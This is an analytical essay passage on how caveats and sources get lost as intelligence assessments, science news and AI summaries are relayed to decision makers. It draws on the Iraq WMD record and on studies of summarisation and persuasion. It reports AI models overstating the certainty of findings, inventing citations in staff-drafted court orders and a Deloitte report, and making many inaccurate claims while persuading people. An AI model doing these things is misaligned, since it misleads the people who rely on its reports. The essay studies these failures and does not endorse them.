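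That same week, the CIA stopped the claim from reaching the public. On 4 October the White House sent over a draft of President Bush's upcoming Cincinnati speech, which accused Iraq of trying to buy up to 500 tonnes of uranium oxide in Africa. A senior CIA official consulted subject specialists, one of whom doubted the Niger reports, and faxed the White House a request to delete the sentence. The next draft kept the sentence but replaced the figure with "substantial amounts". The official alerted Tenet, who phoned the deputy national security adviser to say that the president should not be a "fact witness" on the matter because the reporting was weak. The speechwriters took the sentence out. The agency then sent a second fax explaining that one of the two mines was flooded, the French controlled the other, and Iraq already had plenty of uranium oxide.

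This relay worked because the official asked people who knew the evidence, checked the next draft and could call on someone senior enough to insist. But on the day of the speech, the CIA commented on an unpublished White House paper and suggested the wording "Sought uranium from Africa to feed the enrichment process". The agency had objected to a sentence in one speech, but nothing carried that objection over to other documents making the same claim.

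In December the State Department prepared a fact sheet that accused Iraq of hiding its efforts to buy uranium from Niger. An official emailed the draft to the intelligence bureau at 11:28 one morning, without giving a deadline. At 1:12 that afternoon the bureau asked to add the word "reported" before "efforts". By then the draft had gone to the press office, and nobody withdrew it.

The claim reached its largest audience in the State of the Union address. Tenet received a paper copy of the draft on 27 January 2003, gave it to an assistant and never read it. Nobody at the CIA could later remember who, if anyone, was responsible for checking it. The head of the agency's weapons centre discussed the uranium line by phone with a White House official. Both recalled that they discussed whether it would expose secret sources, but did not discuss whether it was credible. They agreed to cite the British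 dossier, which was already public. On 28 January, Bush told Congress that "the British government has learned" that Saddam Hussein had recently sought significant quantities of uranium from Africa.

In its October fax, the CIA had told the White House that the British were exaggerating. In January the British became the cited source for the claim, and the word "learned" implied that it was true. The change of source was meant to protect secrets, but it also made a doubtful claim look better supported. The CIA's nuclear analysts told the committee that they still thought Iraq was probably seeking uranium in Africa, so the January relays were not simply suppressing a known error. The agency had lost track of its earlier objection. A note attached to the claim, recording who had challenged it and why, would have shown that objection to whoever checked the next draft.

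A week later, Colin Powell, the secretary of state, did not include the claim in his speech to the United Nations on Iraq's weapons. One of his staff had asked analysts whether they had anything new on the uranium, learned that they did not, and dropped the subject. In March the International Atomic Energy Agency found that the documents describing the sale were forgeries.

### How a few sources came to look like many

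France had seemed to support the uranium claim independently. In November 2002 a French official told American diplomats that France believed Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. The day after the atomic energy agency delivered its verdict, the US government learned that the French had based their view on the same forged documents. This false corroboration did not require either government to mislead the other.

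The same error can arise within a single publication. The WMD Commission, which Bush appointed to examine American intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, reviewed a limited selection of articles from the President's Daily Brief, the short intelligence summary the president receives each morning. In its 2005 report, it found that the articles had many of the same faults as other intelligence reports, but "in a magnified manner". They often didn't indicate the uncertainty behind a judgement, and some used information from a known fabricator.

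The commission also found that the briefs' headlines and constant repetition gave the impression of many corroborating reports when there were very few sources. A White House release (2005) quotes this passage to show that the president's intelligence had not differed markedly from what Congress received. If so, the format caused much of the false impression. Suppose a brief reports a defector's claim on Monday, mentions it as background on Thursday and gives it a new headline the following week. The president may remember three separate reports, even if each item was accurate. A few words in the later items, such as "from the same defector", would prevent this. An AI system that drafts each day's item separately could create the same impression unless it tracks which items share a source.

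The commission told the president in a letter that the briefs had "overstated the case" that Iraq was rebuilding its weapons programmes. In its report, it recommended restructuring the daily brief and ensuring that the president sees competing conclusions when agencies sharply disagree.

#### Curveball

Repetition was also a problem with an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. German intelligence questioned him and passed summaries to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated about a hundred reports. They all came from one man, whom CIA analysts could not interview, but together they looked like a large body of evidence.

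By the winter of 2002, some CIA officers suspected that Curveball had made up his story. The day before Powell's speech to the United Nations, the only American intelligence official who had met Curveball sent an email questioning his reliability. A CIA manager replied that the war would happen regardless of what Curveball knew. Powell, who had not heard of these doubts, presented the laboratories Curveball had described as established fact. Curveball later admitted that he had invented the laboratories.

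The manager's reply shows how a human relay can drop a warning without disagreeing with it. If the decision already seems made, passing on another caveat looks like wasted effort. The leader may then take the lack of objections as further confirmation.

### Losing caveats to brevity and to pressure

Many caveats in the Iraq intelligence were lost for ordinary reasons, such as a style rule, a misplaced text box or an email that arrived too late. The Senate Intelligence Committee found no evidence that officials had tried to coerce, influence or pressure analysts into changing their judgements about Iraq's weapons. But the White House had refused to let the committee see the president's daily briefs, and the finding did not cover what politicians did with the analysts' work. In 2008 the committee concluded that the administration had repeatedly presented intelligence as fact when it was unsubstantiated,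 contradicted or even nonexistent, according to Rockefeller's Senate speech in the Congressional Record.

In *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, the historian John Prados points out that a draft of the white paper existed in July 2002, before senators had asked for the estimate it supposedly summarised. He sees signs of a publicity campaign in this timing. The Senate committee gives a less dramatic account, in which officials began the paper in May after a White House request and later merged it with the estimate to keep the two consistent. In both accounts, the government wanted a public document before it had a full assessment to base one on.

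Cuts made for brevity should differ from cuts made under pressure. A briefer who is short of time will cut whatever is long or complicated, including caveats that would have helped the leader's case, while one under pressure will cut whatever spoils the preferred answer, however short it is. In *What They Want to Hear*, Julia Curlee (2026), a former CIA analyst, describes how a general in Baghdad in 2005, who was about to speak to the president, sat down at Curlee's laptop, changed "minimal progress" to "progress" and deleted a graph that showed attacks rising. Removing the word "minimal" saved no time, so that edit fits pressure better than brevity.

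Open interference of this kind is probably rare. Curlee considers indirect pressure harder to prove, because leaders can signal the answer they want through the questions they ask and the people they admit to meetings. Analysts who give way can tell themselves they were persuaded. An inquiry that looks for orders to change a judgement would miss most of this, which limits what the Senate committee's finding can show. With an AI system in the chain, the person relaying its advice could also rephrase a question until the system gave the answer leaders wanted, and readers of the final draft would not know about the earlier attempts.

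#### Pressure since 2025

Accounts of the second Trump administration describe pressure on the people who relay intelligence. In January 2025 Curlee, then a National Security Council official, passed on a White House request for an assessment of whether Venezuela's government had directed a criminal gang, Tren de Aragua, to invade the United States. The National Intelligence Council concluded that it had not. When the council's acting chair refused to "rethink" this, the director of national intelligence removed him. The judgement survived, but analysts learned that they might be removed for the next unwelcome one. If an analyst therefore decides not to write a warning, nobody can detect its absence by comparing drafts.

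The CIA has also retracted or revised 19 finished reports. According to The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, the agency says it was removing bias, and it acted after an outside advisory board reviewed hundreds of its products. The agency posted redacted versions of three reports, and several former officials who read them questioned its reasons.

In July 2026 the White House released raw reports to support the president's allegation that China had interfered in the 2020 election. The agencies had jointly concluded that China did not intend to try to affect the election. Curlee points out that one three-page CIA note in the release lacked a date, an issuing office, a description of its sources and the usual language of likelihood. Caveats disappeared in this case because the White House bypassed the analysts who weigh raw reports and explain how far to trust them.

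A CIA survey suggests that concern about political influence on analysis is widespread. Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026) quotes an article in The Atlantic reporting that the number of employees with this worry has risen significantly since Trump returned to office, according to the agency's annual survey on the integrity of its analysis. The results are not public, and it is unclear how many people responded. The survey is also evidence of fear among the staff and doesn't measure how many judgements have changed.

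The administration says it is restoring objectivity. Curlee, a critic who left government, accepts that the CIA director's review of a 2016 assessment of Russian election interference found real problems, including a rushed schedule and the use of a disputed dossier over senior analysts' objections. But a bipartisan Senate inquiry had upheld the original assessment, and Curlee argues that fixing its faults did not require revoking clearances or criminally investigating a former CIA director.

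### Standard terms for doubt

The US and Britain both responded to the Iraq failures with rules about how analysts express doubt. The US Congress passed an intelligence reform act in 2004. Zulauf explains in *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis* that the act requires alternative analysis and proper standards of tradecraft, and gives analysts someone to approach about bias or political influence. Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets out the standards, and a companion directive on sourcing requires analysts to cite the reports they relied on. In Britain, the Butler review led to a new office, the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, which sets common standards.

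The two governments also assigned probability ranges to common words for likelihood. The British ranges below come from the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), and the American ones come from the 2015 version of Directive 203.

| British term | Range | Nearest American term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
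| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more | Almost certain | 95–99% |

British analysts express probability in words because a figure such as 55% would suggest more precision than most intelligence allows. Their scale differs slightly from the American one. A 40% chance is a "realistic possibility" in Britain but "unlikely" in the United States, so a relay who passes an assessment between the two allies can change its apparent meaning without changing the wording.

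A likelihood does not show how good the evidence is, so British assessments also include a confidence rating of high, moderate or low. Analysts base this rating on the information they have, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex or changeable the subject is. They then add a short statement of where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, how to reduce it.

In the ceasefire example, the AI put the chance of collapse at 60%, give or take 15 points. A British analyst who accepted the figure would write "likely". That term covers the top of the AI's range but not the bottom, since 45% is only a "realistic possibility". The more important caveat, that most of the reports came from one side, would lower the confidence rating and appear in the statement beside it. A hurried briefer can quickly say "likely, with low confidence", but explaining why confidence is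 low takes another sentence.

These rules protect caveats better when reports are shortened than when leaders apply pressure. They make it easier to shorten a caveat without losing it and to notice when one is missing. But Curlee points out that Directive 203 binds analysts, not the leaders who bury their work, and that the director of national intelligence can rewrite it. A director can also cite the standards as grounds for withdrawing a report, as the CIA's director did with the 19 reports. Curlee wants Congress to require a written explanation for every such withdrawal and to preserve any dissents.

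#### How readers understand the terms

Agreed definitions help only if readers know them. Sherman Kent, a founder of modern American intelligence analysis, wrote in 1964 about an estimate that had warned of a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but a senior State Department official took the phrase to mean much lower odds. When Kent asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

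There is less evidence on whether the modern scales have solved this problem for senior readers. For *Uncertainty handling in estimative intelligence*, Isaksen and McNaught interviewed eight intelligence analysts and ten experienced Norwegian officers who rely on intelligence, most of them generals or admirals. Both groups generally found it difficult to think analytically about uncertainty. The paper also cites earlier findings that people confuse likelihood with confidence. A minister who makes that mistake might hear "likely, with low confidence" as "not very likely", when it means the estimate rests on weak foundations and could move in either direction. Interviews with ten officers can reveal such difficulties, but measuring them would require showing leaders real assessments and asking what odds they inferred.

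Isaksen and McNaught recommend matching the treatment of uncertainty to the problem instead of using one standard format. That could give a leader more detail where it matters, but a busy reader would have to learn each additional format.

### One rating for an AI's reliability

Two British intelligence bodies, the Joint Intelligence Organisation and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, have considered how to fit AI into this system. They commissioned the study by Hughes and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI. Thirty analysts, assessment staff and other officials took part in interviews and focus groups. Sixteen senior officials joined an election security exercise, in which they received assessments based on the invented outputs of a plausible AI classifier and had to decide what to do.

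All of them scrutinised the AI-based intelligence unusually closely. They were all uncomfortable relying on a model whose reasoning nobody could interpret, and they wanted other evidence to confirm the intelligence. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why, and were willing to investigate an AI finding but not to take drastic action based on it alone. Those who understood the technology dominated parts of the discussion. One participant felt they knew too little about AI to make any decision.

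The officials knew that researchers were watching and that the exercise was about AI, which probably made them more careful than they would be with a routine brief. Unlike them, a minister may not know that AI was involved.

Hughes and colleagues recommend a single rating that combines a model's accuracy with its historic consistency, which would spare such readers most of the technical detail. The rating feeds into both the likelihood term and the confidence statement, and the final product may need only a note that AI was used.

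This saves time and spares leaders figures they may struggle to interpret. Hughes and colleagues cite evidence to Britain's Covid inquiry that the prime minister, Boris Johnson, had struggled with statistics and graphs during the pandemic. A minister with that difficulty would gain little from a table of error rates. The analyst has more time to interpret those figures, and usually more training.

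A single accuracy rating can hide differences that matter a great deal to a leader. Suppose two classifiers each examine 1,000 messages, 100 of which come from a hostile state. Classifier A flags 50 of the hostile messages and no innocent ones. Classifier B flags all 100 hostile messages and 50 innocent ones. Each makes 50 mistakes, so both are 95% accurate. But a minister about to accuse another country should prefer a flag from A, because every message A flags is hostile, compared with two-thirds of those B flags. A minister who wants reassurance that nothing is happening should prefer no flags from B, because B misses none of the hostile messages, while A misses half.

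A rating can also go out of date. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which 91% of machine-learning models got worse over time as new data diverged from their training data, so past consistency is a weak guide to a new kind of crisis. Once the rating is merged into an overall judgement, a minister cannot tell whether "low confidence" reflects doubts about the AI, the human sources or the situation itself.

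The officials want confirmation from other sources, but a human report adds little if the AI has already used it, just as France's opinion added little to the Niger documents. A minister who knows only that AI was used cannot ask about this overlap, and the analyst may not know about it either unless the system records its sources.

To limit what gets hidden, Hughes and colleagues recommend keeping the main assessment simple and providing technical details on request, perhaps in an annex. They also suggest optional expert briefings just before major decisions. This is sensible for details that rarely change a decision. But in the 2002 estimate, the State Department's doubts about the uranium appeared in an annex, 60 pages from the claim. A fact that could reverse a decision, such as a high rate of false alarms, belongs beside the judgement it affects.

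The study recommended that the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment provide standard wording on the limits of AI and guidance on when to tell decision makers about its use. The British guidance published eleven months later, in March 2025, explains the likelihood terms and confidence ratings in detail but does not mention AI. It requires analysts to explain what "likely" means, but does not instruct them to tell the minister that an estimate came from a machine. Analysts may have internal rules that go further.

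## Whether caveats and sources survive summaries and staff-written reports

The Iraq documents come from one notorious failure, but researchers can use health news to count how often ordinary relays lose a caveat. A university press office turns a scientific paper into a press release, and a journalist turns the release into a story. The main studies of this chain predate AI drafting, so they show only what people do when they shorten a text for a new audience.

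In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the papers they described and with 668 resulting news stories. They rated causal claims on a seven-step scale from "no relation" through "associated with" and "might increase" to an unqualified "increases". They counted a release or story as exaggerated if its claim was stronger than the paper's.

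| Exaggeration | Share of press releases | Share of news stories after an exaggerated release | Share of news stories after other releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to change behaviour | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Results from animals or cells applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

When a press release exaggerated, journalists left the exaggeration out of 42% of stories for advice, 19% for causal claims and 14% for animal research. By a rough calculation from the same figures, about seven in ten of the stories that overstated a cause came from a release that already did. These are associations, and the same topic may tempt both press officers and journalists to exaggerate. Still, they fit poorly with the information-loss view, under which relays close to the evidence should do best. The press offices could ask the scientists, but they also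 wanted coverage, although exaggerating did not get them significantly more of it.

Publicity may have reduced exaggeration in press releases a little. According to *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, the share of releases that overstated a cause fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015, after Sumner and colleagues published their study. The samples were small enough that the drop could be ordinary fluctuation.

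### Putting the caveats back in

Caveats were rare in the releases that Sumner and colleagues examined. In *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) tried adding them. Nine British press offices sent in 312 releases before publication, and the researchers randomly assigned the edits they would suggest for each. For some, they suggested adding a plain statement of what the evidence could support, such as that an observational study cannot show that wine causes cancer. For others, they suggested matching the headline and main claim to the evidence, using words such as "may" for a correlation. Some releases got both suggestions, and a control group got only an irrelevant synonym change.

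The press offices could refuse the suggested statements, and they adopted 59% of them. Some releases in the other groups already contained one. About 40% of releases in the groups meant to receive a statement therefore had one, against 17% in the other groups. The result was weak because this contrast was so small. Such a statement appeared in 15% of news stories for the groups meant to receive one and 10% for the others, a difference that could be chance.

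Adams and colleagues also compared stories by what the published release had said. A caveat about cause and effect appeared in 20% of stories when the release contained one and in under 1% when it did not, so journalists usually dropped the caveat and almost never added one themselves. This comparison was not randomised, but journalists work from the release, so a caveat there plausibly led to one in the story.

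Cautious wording survived much better, as it had in the Iraq white paper. For observational studies, 64% of stories made a cautious main claim when the release did, compared with 34% when it did not. A relay who wants a doubt to reach the reader should therefore put it in the same sentence as the claim. Adams and colleagues found no sign that this reduces news coverage. Releases with an explicit caveat got coverage more often than those without, 66% against 52%.

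### Retelling by word of mouth

Unlike journalists, who have the release in front of them, a briefer answering a minister's questions often works from memory. Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, studied spoken retelling in 15 chains of up to ten people. The first person in each chain read media articles about the benefits and harms of triclosan, a widely used and controversial antibacterial agent. That person told a second person about triclosan in an open conversation, the second told a third, and so on.

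In a typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information. Only 13 reached the next conversation, and three reached the last, all distorted. People along the way added seven new items, two of which were among the five mentioned in the final conversation.

The losses were heaviest at the start and later settled at about a 20% chance of losing an item at each hand-off, so they did not follow the constant rate that simple compounding assumes. If official chains behave similarly, removing a fourth relay would preserve much less information than improving the first.

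The share of negative statements grew along the chains. People who thought triclosan dangerous tended to drop the reassuring points and keep the alarming ones, although the correlation was modest (0.25). The chains also diverged. On average, 53% of what people said at the start of one chain was missing from another, and by the tenth position this had risen to 87%. Two ministers briefed through separate chains could therefore receive accounts with very little in common. These conversations are a harsh test, however, because the participants could not go back to the articles and had no professional duty to be accurate.

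### Whether machines summarise less carefully than people

When an AI is part of the chain, it often writes the first summary. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, checked 4,900 summaries by ten models against the original scientific texts. They looked for three ways of broadening a conclusion: dropping the limits on who it applied to, changing a past result into a present-tense fact, and turning a description into a recommendation. One trial found that the drug dulaglutide, at particular weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for these patients.

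For 100 medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had expert summaries from NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for physicians. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than the articles'. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). That gap depends on which people and which AI models are compared. The AI summaries would have compared much better with the work of the university press offices, which exaggerated a third or more of the time, than with that of experts writing for colleagues.

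The models differed widely too. Anthropic's Claude models did not broaden conclusions significantly more than the original abstracts did, but they were not compared with the experts. ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 were among the worst, and newer models generally did worse than older ones. Telling a model not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, so people who relay AI summaries can't assume that asking for care will produce it.

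#### Newer models

Those models are old. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested more recent ones on a related question, whether rewriting a sentence changes how certain it sounds. They asked the models to rewrite single scientific findings as if for The New York Times and to paraphrase sentences from radiology reports. Another model judged which version sounded more certain, and its judgements matched the average human view more closely than a typical individual's did.

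| Model | News rewrites that changed the certainty | News rewrites that raised it | Radiology paraphrases that changed the certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 15% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 32% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70% | 50% | 19% |

Newer models still change how certain findings sound, though the direction now varies by model. GPT-5.4 made findings sound less certain about twice as often as it made them sound more certain, while Gemini did the opposite. Human-written news stories about the same findings changed the certainty in 24% of cases. Belem and colleagues warn that this is only a rough comparison, since the journalists had other aims and extra context.

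When the researchers in this study told five smaller models to preserve the meaning, invent nothing and keep the original level of certainty, the share of distorted news rewrites fell from 64% to 42%. The remaining errors were about evenly split between too certain and not certain enough. This would be a real improvement for an organisation that reads thousands of summaries and worries about a general drift towards alarm, but a minister who acts on one summary would still have a large chance of getting a distorted one.

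People also still write better longer summaries than models in some respects. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), human judges compared human-written summaries with those of five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They rated the human summaries more informative and more faithful to the source, by 0.17 to 0.51 points on a five-point scale, but found those by GPT-5.4 and Claude more coherent. The ratings did not count caveats separately, but they suggest how a relay could be misled, because someone whose AI summary reads better than a colleague's has little reason to open the source.

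#### Summaries of summaries

When one AI system summarises another's output, caveats can be lost before any person sees the text. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed an invented news article about library renovations through a chain of 100 calls to Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, each with the instruction to share the important parts with the next AI agent. They ran the chain 100 times. On average, about nine of the 26 details they tracked survived, and the text shrank from 195 words to about 50. Most of the details that were lost disappeared in the first 20 steps. The name of the city survived every time, but hedges, such as the statement that the budget was "likely to increase", typically disappeared after a single step.

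Real systems rarely have 100 steps, but a hedge that lasts only one step could be lost in any chain. The instruction to pass on only the important parts also encouraged cuts, and a different instruction might have protected the hedges. Belem and colleagues asked only for paraphrases and still found that the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of radiology sentences sound more certain after one rewrite and 40% after five.

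Repeated summarising can also make a wild claim sound reasonable. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a passage on artificial sweeteners, from extremely tentative to absurdly confident. After 100 steps, all ten were close to the same moderate level of assertiveness. An analyst who receives a measured summary therefore can't tell whether the original was measured. In follow-up experiments, people rated the passed-along texts as more credible and polished than the originals but remembered fewer facts from them.

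### What a relay can restore

At the end of each library chain, Ghafouri and Ferrara asked the model to rewrite the message for a human reader. The number of surviving details went from 8.7 to 8.8. The model had only the last message to work from, and a person with only that message could do little better. A doctor reading that dulaglutide is effective and safe might wonder how long the trial lasted, but would have to open the article to learn that it was 26 weeks.

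A human relay can thus restore a caveat that an AI left out, but only by reading the original. Expertise helps the relay choose which originals to read, but it helps less when the broadened sentence sounds like something an expert might have written. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that scientists, laypeople and two leading AI models interpret general statements such as "parental warmth is protective" differently. The models may read such a sentence more broadly than its author meant and summarize it accordingly. A scientist checking that summary could read the narrower meaning into it from habit and pass it on to a minister who will not read it that way.

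In 2025, it was not safe to rely on another model to compare a summary with its source. *Sci2Pol* (2025), a test of how well models turn scientific papers into policy briefs, found that even leading models often marked overstated claims as fully supported and missed caveats in the paper. Newer models may be better at this. An organisation could test both its software and its staff by planting overstatements in summaries and measuring how many each catches.

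Reading the original sources takes up some of the time the summary was meant to save. If an analyst opens the sources for one summary in five, chosen at random, the minister still misses about four-fifths of the caveats that the AI dropped. The analyst would make better use of the same hours by checking the summaries whose conclusions would trigger a high-stakes decision.

### Documents that hid their source

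A staff-written document can also omit that an AI helped write it. Two US federal judges withdrew court orders in 2025 after staff had used AI to draft them. In each case, the judge was the decision maker and a junior staff member was the relay.

On 20 July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. The order named plaintiffs who were not in the case, misquoted the law and cited cases that do not appear to exist, according to News From The States. In a letter to Chuck Grassley, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Wingate said a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity as a "foundational drafting assistant". Drafts in Wingate's chambers normally go through several levels of review, including software that checks citations, but this one went onto the public docket without them. Lawyers for the state's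 attorney general asked for a correction, and Wingate replaced the order.

In New Jersey, an intern for Judge Julien Neals used ChatGPT on an opinion. FedScoop reported that Neals wrote that the intern had acted "without authorization, without disclosure", and against the rules of both the chambers and the intern's law school. The chambers' ban on AI had been verbal, and Neals has since put it in writing. According to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*, this draft also skipped the usual review, and litigants again noticed the mistakes.

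By the judges' accounts, the review never took place in either case, so neither shows reviewers reading an AI draft and missing its errors. The orders had a judge's authority without the checking that people assume lies behind it, which makes them unusually clear examples of laundering, though apparently nobody planned it. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Senator Grassley rejected the explanation as an excuse, arguing that a lawyer could not blame a paralegal for an error-ridden brief and that judges are accountable in the same way.

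Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that other judges and law professors see more to gain from adopting AI than from banning it. One weakness of a ban is that it gives staff who relay AI output a reason to hide where it came from. The intern's supervisor might have checked the draft more carefully after hearing that ChatGPT had helped to write it.

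#### Deloitte's report in Australia

Consultants can be relays too. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the system that automates penalties for jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. The department published the report in 2025. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited academic works that did not exist, including a book attributed to one of his colleagues but outside that colleague's field. The report also attributed an invented quotation to a court judgment.

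Deloitte issued a corrected version that October and agreed to refund part of the fee. The new version disclosed for the first time that Deloitte staff had used a GPT-4o model. The firm's reviewers should have caught the invented references before delivery, and the department could have checked some of them before publication. The department maintained that the findings and recommendations were unaffected. That may be right, but readers could not use the invented references to check whether the findings had support.

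All three documents were public, outsiders with relevant knowledge read them closely, and the litigants had a strong motive to look for mistakes. A confidential briefing has few readers, most of them on the same side, so a similar fault could go unnoticed for years. Invented references are among the easiest AI errors to prove, since anyone can search for the cited work. D.C. Bar's *Guardrails First* cites a database that had recorded 808 US court cases involving AI-invented material by March 2026. Dropped caveats would be much harder to count, because an omitted sentence leaves nothing to look up.

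### Warnings attached to a score

In the 2016 Loomis case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court tried to make sure that caveats reach the judge when a corrections agent, acting as the relay, passes on COMPAS scores in a presentence report. It ordered warnings that the developer keeps secret how it calculates the scores, and that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population. The warnings must also say that some studies have questioned whether the tool classifies too many minority offenders as high risk, and that such tools need regular adjustment as populations change.

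Because the wording is compulsory, an agent short of space cannot cut it. The ruling contains no evidence that the warnings change sentences, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. Unlike the disclosures in the lie-detection experiment, the Wisconsin warnings don't state how accurate the tool is, so a judge who wants to discount a score can't tell by how much. They are also the same for every defendant, so they can't help a judge tell a doubtful score from a sound one, and judges who have read them many times may start to skip them.

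Researchers could look for an effect by comparing the sentences of defendants just above and just below the "high risk" cutoff, before and after the ruling. If the warnings work, the gap should have narrowed.

### When less detail leads to better decisions

Removing detail from an AI's advice can improve decisions, as Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) found in *Calibrated Coarsening*. They asked 150 professional loan specialists to approve or deny simplified versions of real applications, and paid a small bonus for each correct decision. Some specialists had no AI advice, some saw the AI's score as a probability, and others learned only whether the score was above a stated threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%.

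Specialists who saw a yes-or-no signal with the threshold set at 50% were the most accurate, by 4 percentage points over those who saw the full probability and by 6 over those without AI. They also decided about 7% faster than those who saw the full probability. The other two thresholds did less well, so the benefit came from the choice of threshold as well as from the signal's simplicity.

Removing information can help. Suppose a specialist distrusts the AI and approves a loan only if the AI puts the chance of repayment at 70% or more. The specialist refuses a loan scored at 60%, although approval is the better choice under the experiment's rules. If the specialist instead hears only that the score is above 50%, and that such scores average 75%, the specialist approves the loan. The specialist can no longer tell a score of 60% from one of 95%, but both called for approval, and the specialist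 was misusing the difference.

This works under fairly narrow conditions. The specialists' own judgement added nothing to the AI's prediction, so they lost little when they couldn't weigh its score against other evidence. An analyst with a source that the AI never saw needs to know whether the AI was nearly undecided or almost certain. Both kinds of mistake were also equally bad for the specialists, which is why 50% was the right threshold. A minister who would bring embassy staff home at a 20% risk of collapse needs a threshold of 20%. If the risk were 35%, the minister couldn't tell from "below 50%" that it was high enough to act on. Dreyfuss and Hoong cite an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which online participants checking facts did no better with coarser signals than with full ones.

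Software applied the threshold in the loan experiment, but a human relay could follow the same kind of rule. Intelligence analysts already do something similar in words when they give confidence ratings. A relay helps by rounding a number when the lost digits can't change the decision, provided the rule is fixed in advance and the reader knows it. Limits on scope and sourcing need different treatment, because readers can't guess them from what remains. A minister who hears "more likely than not" knows there was a more exact figure and can ask for it, but has no reason to ask about the sources if the relay leaves out that most of the reports came from one side.

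## Whether the relay is persuaded first

An analyst who spends an hour questioning an AI system about the ceasefire sees far more of its arguments than the minister will, and may come away sincerely arguing the AI's case. This could undermine the filtering view, which depends on relays being harder to persuade than the people they brief.

### What a written account spares the minister

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared talking to an AI with reading what it writes. Across three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after the researchers tried to change their minds. Most chatted for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. Some only read a 200-word message written by an AI. Conversation with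 GPT-4o shifted opinions 2.9 points further than its text did (41% more), and conversation with GPT-4.5 shifted them 3.6 points further (52% more). These figures imply that the texts shifted opinions by about seven points and the conversations by about ten. Some smaller studies had found no such advantage.

Reading the AI's text instead of talking to it would thus reduce the effect on the minister by about a third, but a printout would achieve that without a relay. The analyst still shifts by the full ten points. If the minister gives the analyst's view a weight of 0.8, about eight of those points reach the minister, compared with seven from the printout. The relay reduces the AI's influence more than the printout does only if the weight is below about 0.7 or the analyst corrects some of the AI's case before passing it on. This calculation is rough because it treats a shift in political opinion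 like a shift in an estimate.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models against human persuaders to find the source of the models' advantage. The humans included 56 elite debaters, who researched the issues in advance and competed for cash prizes. The models shifted opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the AI was limited to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its 4.1-point lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared.

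So a four-minute briefing protects the minister mainly by limiting how many claims the minister hears. The experiments do not show why hearing more claims is more persuasive. One possibility the researchers mention is that a longer list is more likely to include an argument that appeals to the listener. If so, brevity protects the minister less than it seems to, because a briefer who knows the minister well can pick out that argument.

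The conditions that made the AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. In the most persuasive conditions of the 2025 experiments, the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. In the average condition, it made between five and six, 16% of them inaccurate. A relay would therefore have six or seven false claims to catch after one of the most persuasive conversations, compared with about one after an average conversation. The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims, since a model told to use invented information was no more persuasive than the same model without that instruction.

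People were poor at noticing the errors. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Accuracy varied widely between models, and some were more accurate than the human persuaders, so an organisation can reduce this problem by choosing its system carefully.

#### How far this applies to analysts

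The participants were members of the public discussing politics, and an intelligence analyst working on a familiar subject should be harder to persuade. In 2026, the AI's lead over human persuaders was modestly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew relatively little (7.0 points).

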